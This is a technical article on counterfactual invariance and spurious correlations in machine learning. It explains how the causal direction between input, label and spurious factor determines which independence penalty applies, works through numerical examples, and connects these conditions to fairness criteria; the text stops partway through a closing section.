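# Counterfactual invariance: how the right debiasing penalty depends on causal direction

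## Spurious factors, causal graphs and what invariance means

A machine-learning predictor is counterfactually invariant to a factor if changing that factor, along with everything the factor affects in the input, would leave the prediction unchanged. The idea comes from work on spurious correlations, which are patterns that a model learns from its training data but that its makers do not want it to use. For instance, a sentiment classifier has learned one if its output changes when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Practitioners look for such faults by editing an input and watching the output, which is called stress testing. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) restated this practice in terms of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. They found that the right way to train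 an invariant predictor depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

Their first example is a model that reads a product review and predicts how many "helpful" votes it will get from other users of the site. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. In the field's notation, the review text is the input X, the number of votes is the label Y, and the predictor is a function f. The sentiment is the spurious factor Z, a property that may affect the input but that the analyst has decided should not affect the prediction.

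Suppose the site's records show that positive reviews collect more "helpful" votes. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, and readers may reward the detail. Alternatively, sentiment may have no effect on votes. If books attract warmer reviews than other products, and book buyers also click "helpful" more readily, sentiment and votes will rise together because of the product type. Both explanations could produce the same correlation, but under the second, changing the sentiment of a given shoe review would not change its votes.

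Such accounts are hard to separate in real voting data. For *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009) collected over four million Amazon reviews of about 675,000 books. The share of voters who found a review helpful fell steadily as its star rating moved away from the book's average. Voters may dislike dissent, or people who rate near the average may write better reviews. To hold the text fixed, the researchers looked for reviews copied from one book's page to another's, and found 8,313 pairs in which at least 70 percent of the sentences were near-duplicates. Across all pairs, the average difference in helpfulness was close to zero. But when they grouped the pairs by how far each copy's rating was from its book's average, the copy nearer the average tended to do better. The quality of the text therefore cannot be the whole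 explanation, but showing this required pairs of nearly identical texts, which few datasets contain.

Even a full account of what influences readers' votes would not determine which factors are spurious. A site that wants to forecast votes has reason to keep every feature that readers respond to, including their preference for praise, but a site that wants to rank reviews by quality may not. Veitch and colleagues therefore treat "spurious" as a judgement that each analyst makes for a particular use. Causal inference lets the analyst state that judgement exactly and work out what follows from it.

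### Causal graphs and the independences they imply

A causal graph records assumptions about what affects what. Each variable is a node, and an arrow stands for a possible direct effect. A missing arrow is the stronger assumption, because it rules out a direct effect. A standard example, from Judea Pearl's textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and the wetness makes the pavement slippery.

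A graph of this kind implies conditional independences that we can check for in data. Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once we know C, learning B does not change the probabilities of A. Over a whole year, rain and the sprinkler are dependent because both vary with the season. Within a single season they are independent, provided the sprinkler follows a preset calendar schedule and is not adjusted to the weather.

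The rule for reading such facts off a graph is called d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional"). One traces every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and checks whether the variables one is conditioning on, that is, holding at known values, block it. Three patterns matter:

- In a chain, A → M → B, dependence passes along the path until one conditions on M.
- In a fork, A ← M → B, the same holds: M is a common cause, and conditioning on it blocks the path.
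- In a collider, A → M ← B, M is a common effect. The path is blocked from the start, and conditioning on M, or on anything that M affects, opens it.

If the conditioning variables block every path between two variables, those two are conditionally independent in every probability distribution compatible with the graph. For example, rain and the sprinkler are connected by one path with a fork at the season and another with a collider at the wet pavement. Conditioning on the season blocks the first path, and the collider already blocks the second, so rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season. Also conditioning on the pavement being slippery makes them dependent again, because slipperiness is an effect of the collider.

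The collider rule surprises most people. Pearl's illustration is a graduate school that admits anyone with either high grades or special musical talent. Suppose that each trait occurs in half of all applicants and that the two are independent. The four combinations are then equally common, and the school rejects only applicants with neither trait. All admitted students with low grades are musical, compared with half of those with high grades. The traits are therefore negatively correlated among admitted students, even though they are independent among applicants, because a student who lacks one must have the other. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000), a short tutorial on the rule, gives the usual name for this effect, "explaining away".

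The converse of the rule is slightly weaker. If some path stays open, the variables are dependent in almost all distributions compatible with the graph, but not in all of them, because effects can cancel exactly. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation has occurred. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, caution that a distribution can satisfy faithfulness and still lie arbitrarily close to one that violates it. A real dependence may therefore be too weak to detect in a finite sample.

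Forks and colliders also explain the two ways a spurious factor Z can become correlated with a label Y when neither affects the other. In confounding, an unobserved common cause produces the correlation. The product type in the book example is a confounder, the middle node of a fork, which the analyst has not recorded. In selection, the correlation arises because inclusion in the data depends on both Y and Z. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts score within the dataset even if it does not among films at large. Inclusion in the dataset is the collider, and everyone who uses the dataset conditions on it, even unintentionally. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the same problem in epidemiological studies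 of hospital patients, where risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear negatively associated.

### Potential outcomes and the definition

Causal graphs describe populations, but stress tests concern single examples, for which causal inference has a second notation called potential outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' running example, a job-training programme, each person has two potential outcomes: the employment they would have after the programme and the employment they would have without it. Under an assumption called consistency, the observed outcome equals the potential outcome for whichever option the person took. The other outcome is unobserved, and more data on that person cannot reveal it.

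For the review model the potential outcomes are texts. X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z been z, with everything that Z does not affect left alone. If the reviewer was pleased, the site holds X(positive), and X(negative) is the review that the same person would have written about the same shoes in a worse mood. With this notation the requirement on the predictor becomes exact. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that, whichever two values z and z′ of the spurious factor one compares,

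f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost surely.

"Almost surely" permits exceptions only if their total probability is zero, so the equality must in effect hold for every individual review. A weaker condition requires only that the predictions have the same distribution under z as under z′. Fawkes and Evans, in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023), prove that the strict condition implies the weaker one, but that the converse fails in general. Suppose a model labels half of all reviews "helpful", and reversing any review's sentiment would flip its label. Half the reviews would still be labeled "helpful" after the reversal, so the distribution would stay the same even though every prediction had changed.

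The same gap separates questions about interventions from questions about counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. Across all flips, calling heads and calling tails win equally often, so the average effect of the choice is zero. But because this flip landed tails, calling tails would have won you $10,000. Counterfactual claims like this one depend on how one individual's potential outcomes relate to each other. Even a randomised experiment cannot reveal that relation, because it also shows only one outcome per individual. Counterfactual invariance is a claim of this kind, so it cannot be observed directly in ordinary training data.

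The definition also requires more than invariance to an edited word. An unhappy customer would probably have written a different review throughout, perhaps a shorter one, and X(negative) includes all of those differences. "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!" are an easily made approximation to a spurious-factor pair, which is two versions of one example that differ only in Z and its effects. The definition doesn't mention the label, so a model that gives every review the same score is perfectly invariant but useless. Invariance is therefore a constraint to impose on a predictor while also trying to make it accurate.

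### Three parts of the input

To determine which features an invariant predictor may use, Veitch and colleagues divide the text into parts based only on its causal relations with Y and Z. This avoids what they call the "herculean task" of drawing a graph of everything in a review that might matter, such as topic, tone and quality of writing. No one has to say what the parts mean or locate them in the text.

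The invariant part, written X⊥Z, is the part of the input that Z does not causally affect. (Here ⊥ is part of the name and does not mean statistical independence.) A review's topic would belong to this part if reviewers choose their topics regardless of mood. A second part, X⊥Y, has no causal connection with the label, though Z may affect it. The choice between "great" and "bad" belongs to this part if readers do not care about it when they vote. The rest of the input is tied to both Z and the label. In the shoe reviews, it would include the additional detail that enthusiasm prompts and readers reward.

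A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on X⊥Z alone. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a part exists whenever Z takes discrete values, such as positive and negative. Their argument supposes that each review comes with a complete list of its potential versions, one for every value of Z. An intervention on Z changes which version gets written but not the list, so any prediction that depends only on the list is invariant. Conversely, the list and the actual value of Z together determine the review that the site observes. If the prediction still varied with Z once the list was fixed, two versions of one review would receive different predictions, and the predictor would not be invariant. X⊥Z is then the information that one could recover both from the review as written and from the list.

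Invariance can therefore discard useful information. Detail that comes from enthusiasm makes a review more helpful, but an invariant predictor must ignore it because it would have been absent if the reviewer had been less pleased. Nothing useful is lost when the association between Y and Z is purely spurious, meaning that the rest of X gives no further information about Y once Z and the invariant part of X are known. The shoe reviews would meet that condition if readers ignored the detail.

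### Text that causes the label, and text that the label causes

Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so predicting the votes from the text is a causal-direction problem, one in which the input is a cause of the label. The same reviews can also be used for a problem with the opposite causal direction. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" (boots, for instance, typically do not). The product had its category before anyone reviewed it, and the category affects what reviewers write, so this is an anticausal problem, one in which the label is a cause of the input. In both tasks, the spurious factor was sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy.

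| Part of the text | Arrows when the label is helpfulness votes (causal direction) | Arrows when the label is product category (anticausal) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant part, X⊥Z | from this part to Y | from Y to this part |
| Part unconnected to Y, X⊥Y | from Z to this part | from Z to this part |
| Part tied to both | from Z to this part, and from this part to Y | from Y and from Z, both to this part |

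Each graph also has a dashed line between Y and Z, which stands for confounding or selection. This association leads an ordinary predictor to rely on words that have no causal connection with the label Y, because those words indicate Z and Z predicts Y.

The important difference between the graphs is in the bottom row of the table, the part of the text tied to both the label and the spurious factor. In the causal-direction graph, this part is the middle of a chain, and sentiment affects votes through it. In the anticausal graph, it is a collider. A phrase such as "faded in the wash" depends on the product being a garment and on the customer being dissatisfied, and neither of those causes the other. A predictor takes the text as input, so it conditions on the collider. Veitch and colleagues give an example from film reviews, where the label is the star rating and the spurious factor is the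 genre. If the comic actor Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, then genre and rating are dependent among reviews that mention Sandler, even if they are independent across all reviews.

The distinction between the two kinds of problem goes back to Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, who credit earlier work by Amos Storkey with some of the cases they treat. They studied one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause, and assumed that the mechanism that turns cause into effect contains no information about how the cause is distributed. When the input is the cause, a change in the distribution of inputs gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, and additional unlabelled inputs do not help to estimate it. Neither conclusion holds when the input is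 the effect, as in their example of recognising handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 is the label and causes the image. Schölkopf later recalled, in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), that the group had hoped to build robust classifiers out of causal mechanisms, and then noticed that most classifiers were predicting causes from effects. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, applied the distinction to language tasks, classing summarisation as causal and review sentiment classification as anticausal. Veitch and colleagues added the third variable, Z, and found that the two graphs then call for different training penalties.

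### A label that does not respond, and a factor that carries no information

A feature can affect a label without carrying information about it, and can carry information about a label without affecting it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed both cases with a toy grammar. The paper was a reply to Matt Gardner and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their proposal is close to a statistical definition, in which a spurious feature is one that ought to carry no information about the label.

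Each sentence in the grammar names a dish, followed by a linking phrase such as "was" or "wasn't" and an adjective. The sentiment label depends only on the linking phrase and the adjective. A parameter α sets how often pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint. If α = 0.6 and the noun always reveals the dish, 80 percent of sentences about pizza are positive, compared with 20 percent of those about sushi. The noun then strongly predicts the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment.

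For the opposite case, suppose half of the positive sentences contain "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split equally between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" then appears equally often in positive and negative sentences, so on its own it carries no information about the label, even though changing it to "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment. Faithfulness rules out exact cancellations like this one. Eisenstein expects such perfect balance to be vanishingly rare in grammars of any size, so in practice nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree.

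Screening words by their correlation with the label will therefore not find the spurious ones. With other proportions in the same grammar, "delicious" could accompany positive sentiment 80 percent of the time, just as "pizza" does, and the two words would look alike in a table of correlations. Telling them apart requires knowledge of how sentiment works, which has to come from outside the data. Eisenstein writes that the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the identities of the actors. That is a statement about the label, whereas counterfactual invariance is a requirement on the predictor. Analysts usually want a prediction to ignore the actors because the actors do not affect the true sentiment. But an analyst may also require a helpfulness score to disregard sentiment even where sentiment does increase helpfulness votes by leading to longer and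 more detailed reviews.

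## Deriving the independence condition from the causal graph

A counterfactually invariant predictor depends only on X⊥Z, the part of the input that the spurious factor does not affect. If X⊥Z is statistically independent of Z, then the prediction f(X) must be too, because it cannot contain information about Z that X⊥Z lacks. Nobody observes X⊥Z directly, but an analyst who has recorded Z can measure how f(X) varies with Z. Veitch and colleagues used the two causal graphs to work out which independence condition holds in each kind of problem.

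Their theorem has three cases. (Between two variables, with spaces around it, the sign ⊥ does mean statistical independence, and a vertical bar means "given".) If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then:

- in an anticausal problem, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y;
- in a causal-direction problem where Y and Z may be confounded but are not subject to selection, f(X) ⊥ Z;
- in a causal-direction problem where Y and Z may be subject to selection but are not confounded, and where their association is purely spurious, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

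For the review models, f(X) ⊥ Z means the predictions have the same distribution among positive reviews as among negative ones. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y requires this only among reviews with the same label. Every invariant predictor meets the condition for its case, but some predictors that meet it are not invariant.

### The proof, path by path

The proof traces the paths between X⊥Z and Z. Let U be an unobserved common cause of Y and Z, and let S record whether an example entered the dataset. Every example in the dataset has S = 1, so under selection the proof always conditions on S. It does not condition on the text, because the theorem concerns how predictions vary across the whole dataset rather than what one can infer from a single review.

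In the anticausal graph, only one arrow touches X⊥Z, and it comes from Y. In the product-category problem, this is the effect of the category on whatever reviewers would write in any mood. Every path to Z therefore starts by going back to Y:

- X⊥Z ← Y ← U → Z, if there is confounding;
- X⊥Z ← Y → S ← Z, if there is selection;
- X⊥Z ← Y → (part tied to both) ← Z.

Since the arrow runs from Y to X⊥Z, Y is a chain or fork node, not a collider, on every path between Z and X⊥Z. Conditioning on Y therefore blocks them all, which gives f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This holds under confounding, selection or both. Without conditioning on Y, the confounding and selection paths stay open, so even a perfectly invariant predictor will usually be correlated with Z.

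In the causal-direction graph, the arrow runs from X⊥Z to Y, so Y can be a collider. Three paths are possible, and conditioning on Y affects them differently.

| Path | Present when | Without conditioning on Y | Conditioning on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X⊥Z → Y ← U → Z | Y and Z are confounded | blocked, unless there is selection | open |
| X⊥Z → Y ← (part tied to both) ← Z | Z affects Y through the text | blocked, unless there is selection | open |
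| X⊥Z → Y → S ← Z | there is selection | open | blocked |

The exceptions in the first two rows arise because, under selection, the dataset conditions on S, which is an effect of the collider Y.

With confounding and no selection, only the first two paths can exist, and the collider at Y blocks both, so f(X) ⊥ Z. The association need not be purely spurious. Enthusiasm may well lead to more detailed and more helpful reviews, and the independence still holds. Conditioning on Y would open both paths and break the independence.

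With selection and no confounding, the selection path is open before conditioning on Y. Suppose a site archives every negative review but only the positive reviews that earned many votes. The positive reviews in the archive will then tend to have popular topics, even if reviewers chose topics regardless of mood. Comparing reviews with the same number of votes removes this dependence, because conditioning on Y blocks the selection path.

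However, the same comparison opens the path through the part tied to both. If readers also reward the detail that enthusiasm produces, then a negative review with many votes probably earned them another way, such as by covering a popular topic. Topic and sentiment would then be dependent among reviews with equal votes. The theorem avoids this by requiring the association to be purely spurious, which removes the arrow from the tied part of the text to Y.

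That last step needs slightly more than the definition provides, because the definition concerns only what the text adds once Z and X⊥Z are known. If the tied part is an exact copy of Z, it adds nothing once Z is known, so the definition is satisfied. But Z still affects Y through that copy, so the path remains open. Faithfulness excludes exact copies. An analyst who relies on this case should argue that Z has no effect on Y through the text, not merely that the text adds no information about Y.

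When confounding and selection are both present in the causal direction, neither independence condition follows. Conditioning on Y blocks the selection path but opens the confounding path.

### An anticausal example

Let the label Y be a fair coin. The input contains a core feature C and a marker that reveals Z. C agrees with Y in 90 percent of examples, and Z agrees with Y in 80 percent. Y causes C, confounding or selection links Y with Z, and C and Z are independent given Y. C is the invariant part of the input, so the predictor f = C is invariant and 90 percent accurate.

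Its predictions still depend on Z. When Z = 1, the label is 1 in 80 percent of cases, so f outputs 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When Z = 0, the probability is 0.26. A marginal penalty would therefore push the model away from f = C. A conditional penalty would not, because f outputs 1 for 90 percent of examples with Y = 1 and 10 percent of examples with Y = 0, whatever the value of Z.

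The marginal penalty can also favour predictors that are not invariant. If we code all three variables as +1 and −1, each has mean zero, and the covariance of C and Z is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The score C − 0.48Z then has zero covariance with Z, so its average is the same for both values of Z, as a simple marginal penalty would require. But flipping Z does not change C, so it changes the score by 0.96.

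A penalty that compares whole distributions instead of averages would detect this score's dependence on Z, but it would miss a predictor that outputs 1 exactly when C and Z agree. C and Z agree in 74 percent of cases for either value of Z, so the predictions are independent of Z even though flipping Z reverses every one of them. This predictor is also useless, with an accuracy of 50 percent. Comparing predictions among examples with the same Y detects the dependence on Z in both cases. Among examples with Y = 1, the score averages 0.32 when Z = +1 and 1.28 when Z = −1, while the agreement predictor outputs 1 in 90 percent of cases for one value of Z and 10 percent for the other.

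### A causal-direction example with confounding

Now let C and Z be independent fair coins, coded as +1 and −1, and let

P(Y = 1) = 0.5 + 0.3C + 0.15Z.

Here C is a cause of the label. An unobserved confounder U always has the same value as Z and raises or lowers the chance that Y = 1, while Z itself has no effect on Y. The invariant predictor is again f = C. It is positive half the time for either value of Z, so a marginal penalty does not penalize it.

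Within a label, the picture changes. The probabilities of Y = 1 for the four combinations are:

| | Z = +1 | Z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| C = +1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| C = −1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Among examples with Y = 1, C is positive in 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.35), or 73 percent, of cases when Z = +1 and in 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.05), or 93 percent, when Z = −1. This effect is called explaining away. If the confounder was unfavourable and the label is still 1, then C was probably favourable. A conditional penalty would therefore push the model away from f = C, the predictor that the analyst wants.

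If we add selection to this example, both conditions fail. Suppose the dataset loses half the examples with Y = 1 and Z = −1. Among the rest, C is positive in 50 percent of cases with Z = +1 but only 41 percent of cases with Z = −1, so f = C is no longer independent of Z. The conditional figures are still 73 and 93 percent, because the selection did not depend on C within each combination of Y and Z.

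Imposing both conditions for safety would not work when Y is binary and correlated with Z, because a predictor that satisfies both cannot tell the labels apart. Under f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the distribution of predictions for a given value of Z is a mixture of the distributions for Y = 1 and Y = 0, weighted by the shares of the two labels at that value. Those shares differ between values of Z. But f(X) ⊥ Z requires the mixtures to match, which is possible only if predictions have the same distribution for both labels.

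### A general rule from adjustment sets

Real problems often include variables that the two graphs leave out. Fawkes and Evans, in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a rule that covers them. It uses a standard idea from effect estimation called a valid adjustment set: a set of variables W such that one can find the effect of Z on an outcome by comparing examples with equal values of W and then averaging over W. For the prediction as outcome, this means

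P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σ_w P(f(X) = y | Z = z, W = w) P(W = w).

The rule is that if f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then f(X) ⊥ Z | W for every valid adjustment set W.

The proof relies on one property of such sets, conditional ignorability, which means that among examples with the same W, the potential predictions f(X(z)) are independent of the value Z actually took. The proof then considers any two values z and z′.

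1. By consistency, the distribution of f(X) among examples with Z = z′ and W = w is the distribution of f(X(z′)) among those examples.
2. By conditional ignorability, f(X(z′)) has the same distribution among examples with Z = z and W = w.
3. By counterfactual invariance, f(X(z′)) equals f(X(z)) for each of those examples.
4. By consistency again, f(X(z)) is the prediction f(X) that they actually receive.

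The predictions therefore have the same distribution for z′ as for z once W is fixed. Unlike the proof by Veitch and colleagues, this argument does not need to construct X⊥Z, so Z need not be discrete.

*On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) gives a graphical test for valid adjustment sets. A causal path from Z to the outcome is one on which every arrow points away from Z. A set passes if it blocks every non-causal path and contains no variable that lies on a causal path after Z, nor any effect of such a variable. Shpitser and colleagues proved that the test is complete, meaning that if a set fails, adjusting for it gives the wrong answer in some causal model with the same graph. They also showed that passing the test implies conditional ignorability.

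In the anticausal graph with confounding, Y passes the test as an adjustment set because it blocks the path from Z back through U and is not an effect of anything on the causal paths from Z through the text to the prediction. In the causal graph with confounding, the empty set passes because the collider at Y already blocks the non-causal paths. Conditioning on Y would open those paths, so Y fails the test.

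Fawkes and Evans state their rule for graphs without a selection variable, so the selection case also requires adding S to the adjustment set with Y. Pearl's older back-door criterion would forbid this because S is an effect of Z, but Shpitser and colleagues' test allows it as long as S is not an effect of the text. If the association is purely spurious, Y and S together pass this test, and restricting to S = 1 gives the third case of the theorem. Estimating an effect in the whole population from a selected sample is harder. Juan Correa and colleagues' criterion for that task, described in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025), distinguishes variables measured only in the selected sample from those also measured in the population.

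The adjustment rule is most useful where the theorem does not apply. Veitch and colleagues say their main limitation is that their graphs have no common cause of Z and X⊥Z. Their own example of confounding by product type arguably has one, because the product type also affects what a review is about. A review that discusses a plot is probably about a book, and so is probably positive, even if the reviewer's mood had no influence on the topic. A predictor that uses only the topic would then be invariant to sentiment but correlated with it, and a marginal penalty would push the model to ignore this legitimate information.

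If the site has recorded the product type, the rule gives a better condition. Conditioning on product type blocks the path from topic through product type to sentiment without opening the collider at the votes, so an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z among reviews of the same product type. In an anticausal problem with such a common cause, one would condition on both the label and the common cause.

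Recording the confounder also helps when confounding and selection both act in the causal direction. If the association is purely spurious, conditioning on Y blocks the selection path but opens the confounding path, which conditioning on U then blocks. This gives f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, U, although every f satisfies this condition if U determines Z, as in the numerical example above.

### The same conditions as fairness criteria

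When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same requirement as counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The independence conditions also have names in this field. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, reduces dozens of proposed statistical criteria to three basic kinds, which a lender's credit model can illustrate:

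- Demographic parity is f(X) ⊥ Z. The lender approves the same share of applicants in every group.
- Equalized odds is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among applicants who would repay, every group has the same approval rate, and likewise among those who would default.
- Calibration across groups is Y ⊥ Z | f(X). Among applicants with the same score, the same share repays in every group.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They favored it partly because a perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies it. Such a predictor violates demographic parity whenever the groups differ in how often Y = 1. Benger and Ligett note in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that no binary classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration except in trivial cases.

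Someone choosing among these criteria can therefore ask which one counterfactual fairness implies. Veitch and colleagues' theorem shows that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the causal direction with confounding, and equalized odds in the other two cases. Anthis and Veitch (2023) extended the correspondence to calibration in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They assume that the association is purely spurious and that the protected attribute shares no unobserved cause with the other variables, and they consider three ways data can become biased.

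The first case is measurement error in the label. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but the records show only crimes that were reported and prosecuted. Race affects prosecution, perhaps through police bias, but not whether the person commits a crime. The path from the invariant part of the input to race runs through the true outcome and the recorded label. The recorded label is a collider on this path because the true outcome and race both affect it. The path is therefore blocked, and an invariant predictor satisfies demographic parity.

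In selection on the label, whether someone is included in the data depends on Y and on the protected attribute. For example, a hospital's data may cover only patients who had laboratory tests, and both illness (Y) and higher socioeconomic status (the protected attribute) may make testing more likely. The path runs through Y to the selection variable, as in the third case of Veitch and colleagues' theorem, so conditioning on Y blocks it and equalized odds follows.

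In the new case, selection on predictors, inclusion depends on the protected attribute and the input, and on the label only through the input. For instance, a bank has repayment data only for its own customers, and people may choose a bank partly based on their finances. This selection opens the path X⊥Z → S ← Z, which does not pass through Y, so neither demographic parity nor equalized odds follows. But every path from Y to Z passes through X⊥Z, so conditioning on X⊥Z blocks them all and gives Y ⊥ Z | X⊥Z.

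A small example shows that one of the three conditions can hold while the other two fail. Let C and Z be independent fair coins in the population, and let Y = 1 in 80 percent of cases with C = 1 and 20 percent of cases with C = 0. If we remove half of the cases with C = 0 and Z = 1, the predictor f = C outputs 1 in 67 percent of the remaining cases with Z = 1 and 50 percent of those with Z = 0. Among cases with Y = 1, the figures are 89 and 80 percent. But among cases with C = 1, Y is still 1 in 80 percent of cases for either value of Z.

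Unlike the other two conditions, calibration does not hold for every invariant predictor. The graph implies that Y is independent of Z given X⊥Z, but an invariant predictor may discard some of the information in X⊥Z. In the same example, a predictor that gives everyone the same score is invariant, but Y = 1 in 60 percent of cases with Z = 1 and 50 percent with Z = 0, so it is not calibrated across groups. The best invariant predictor for a binary label, which outputs the probability of Y = 1 given X⊥Z, is calibrated in this setting.

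Calibration is also not good evidence of invariance. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that the most accurate possible score, the probability of Y = 1 given the whole input, is calibrated in every group identifiable from the input. In the anticausal example above, this score is calibrated for both values of Z but is not invariant, because when C is 1 it falls from 97 percent to 69 percent if Z changes from 1 to 0. Under selection on predictors, however, the most accurate score depends only on X⊥Z, because selecting on the input and the protected attribute does not change how the label depends on the input. With enough data, ordinary training would therefore need no penalty.

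Anthis and Veitch checked the three correspondences on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records used to predict income. They assigned each person a simulated protected attribute at random, let it alter the input, and introduced each kind of bias in turn. To build a counterfactually fair predictor, they trained an ordinary model on the input and the attribute, then averaged its outputs for each person over the two values of the attribute, using fixed weights. If the association is purely spurious, the ordinary model uses only X⊥Z and the attribute, so the average depends on X⊥Z alone. The sizes of the gaps between the two groups were as follows, where zero means the predictor satisfies the criterion exactly.

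| Criterion | Gap under measurement error | Gap under selection on the label | Gap under selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | 0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | 0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

In each column, the criterion that the graph implies has the smallest gap, and the other two gaps are at least 19 times as large. Since the experimenters built the biases themselves, the result confirms the derivation but does not show that real datasets fit one of the three patterns.

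### Where the correspondence breaks down

Anthis and Veitch describe counterfactual fairness as equivalent to the matching criterion. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) argues against such claims of equivalence. Silva, one of the original proponents of counterfactual fairness, was replying to a different paper that had equated it with demographic parity.

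Silva's counterexample has one normally distributed input, such as a test score, whose mean and spread differ between two groups. The predictor expresses each person's score in standard deviations from their own group's average. These predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person one standard deviation above their own group's average would also have been one standard deviation above the other group's average had they belonged to it. But if a person's two potential scores, one for each group, have correlation ρ, this person's expected position in the other group is only ρ standard deviations above its average. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, and ρ cannot be estimated from data because nobody observes both potential scores of one person.

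Anthis and Veitch exclude cases like this by assuming faithfulness, including for the prediction itself. This is a strong assumption for a trained model, because a training penalty pushes the model towards exact cancellations, whereas the usual defence of faithfulness is that these rarely occur by chance. In the score C − 0.48Z, for example, the direct dependence on Z offsets the correlation between C and Z. It is safer to use the correspondence only to infer the statistical criterion from counterfactual fairness.

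Even in that direction, the result depends on the graph being right, including how people were selected into the dataset. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) examine the common argument that a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy demographic parity because nothing in the data causes a person's sex. They accept the premise for the general population but point out that fairness datasets rarely cover that population. Their main example is a dataset of law students. Whether people apply to law school depends on their grades and test scores, and probably on their sex, since some men who applied might have been deterred had they been born female. Selection then links sex to the potential grades of the people in the data, so a counterfactually fair predictor need not satisfy demographic parity.

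Fawkes and colleagues could test this directly on the Adult dataset, which includes everyone in the census sample who meets fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours. Women entered the dataset at a little under half the rate of men. If selection had left potential outcomes independent of sex, any given woman's chance of inclusion would have been about twice as high had she been male. But a woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so her chance could not have doubled. The independence therefore fails for the real attribute in this dataset, although it held for Anthis and Veitch's simulated attribute before they introduced their biases.

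Even when the correspondence holds, it can lead to a conclusion that few people would want. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in an unconfounded model of Berkeley graduate admissions. In the Berkeley data, women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men, but the difference disappeared within departments because women applied to more competitive ones. The overall rates violate demographic parity, so admissions in this model were not counterfactually fair, even though the violation may come entirely from applicants' choices of department. Counterfactual invariance rules out every effect of Z on the prediction, including effects that an analyst might consider legitimate, so anyone who wants to permit some of them needs a narrower requirement.

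### Which condition goes with which structure

In the table below, selection means that inclusion depends on Y and Z unless the row says otherwise. In every row except the one on product type, Z and X⊥Z are assumed to have no common cause.

| Direction | What links Y and Z | Condition that an invariant predictor satisfies | Name in fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | confounding, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | equalized odds |
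| Causal | confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z | demographic parity |
| Causal | errors in the recorded label that depend on Z | f(X) ⊥ Z | demographic parity |
| Causal | confounding, with a recorded common cause W of Z and X⊥Z, such as product type | f(X) ⊥ Z given W | conditional demographic parity |
| Causal | selection only, purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | equalized odds |
| Causal | selection, association not purely spurious | neither f(X) ⊥ Z nor f(X) ⊥ Z given Y follows | none |
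| Causal | confounding and selection | neither follows; if the association is purely spurious and U is recorded, f(X) ⊥ Z given Y and U | none |
| Causal | selection on Z and X⊥Z, purely spurious association | Y ⊥ Z given f(X), for the best invariant predictor only | calibration |

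## Establishing which causal structure the data have

To choose the right independence condition, an analyst has to know how the input, the label and the spurious factor came to be related. Datasets seldom record this, so the analyst has to find out how people collected and labelled the examples. Four questions cover what the conditions depend on:

1. Which came first, the input or the label?
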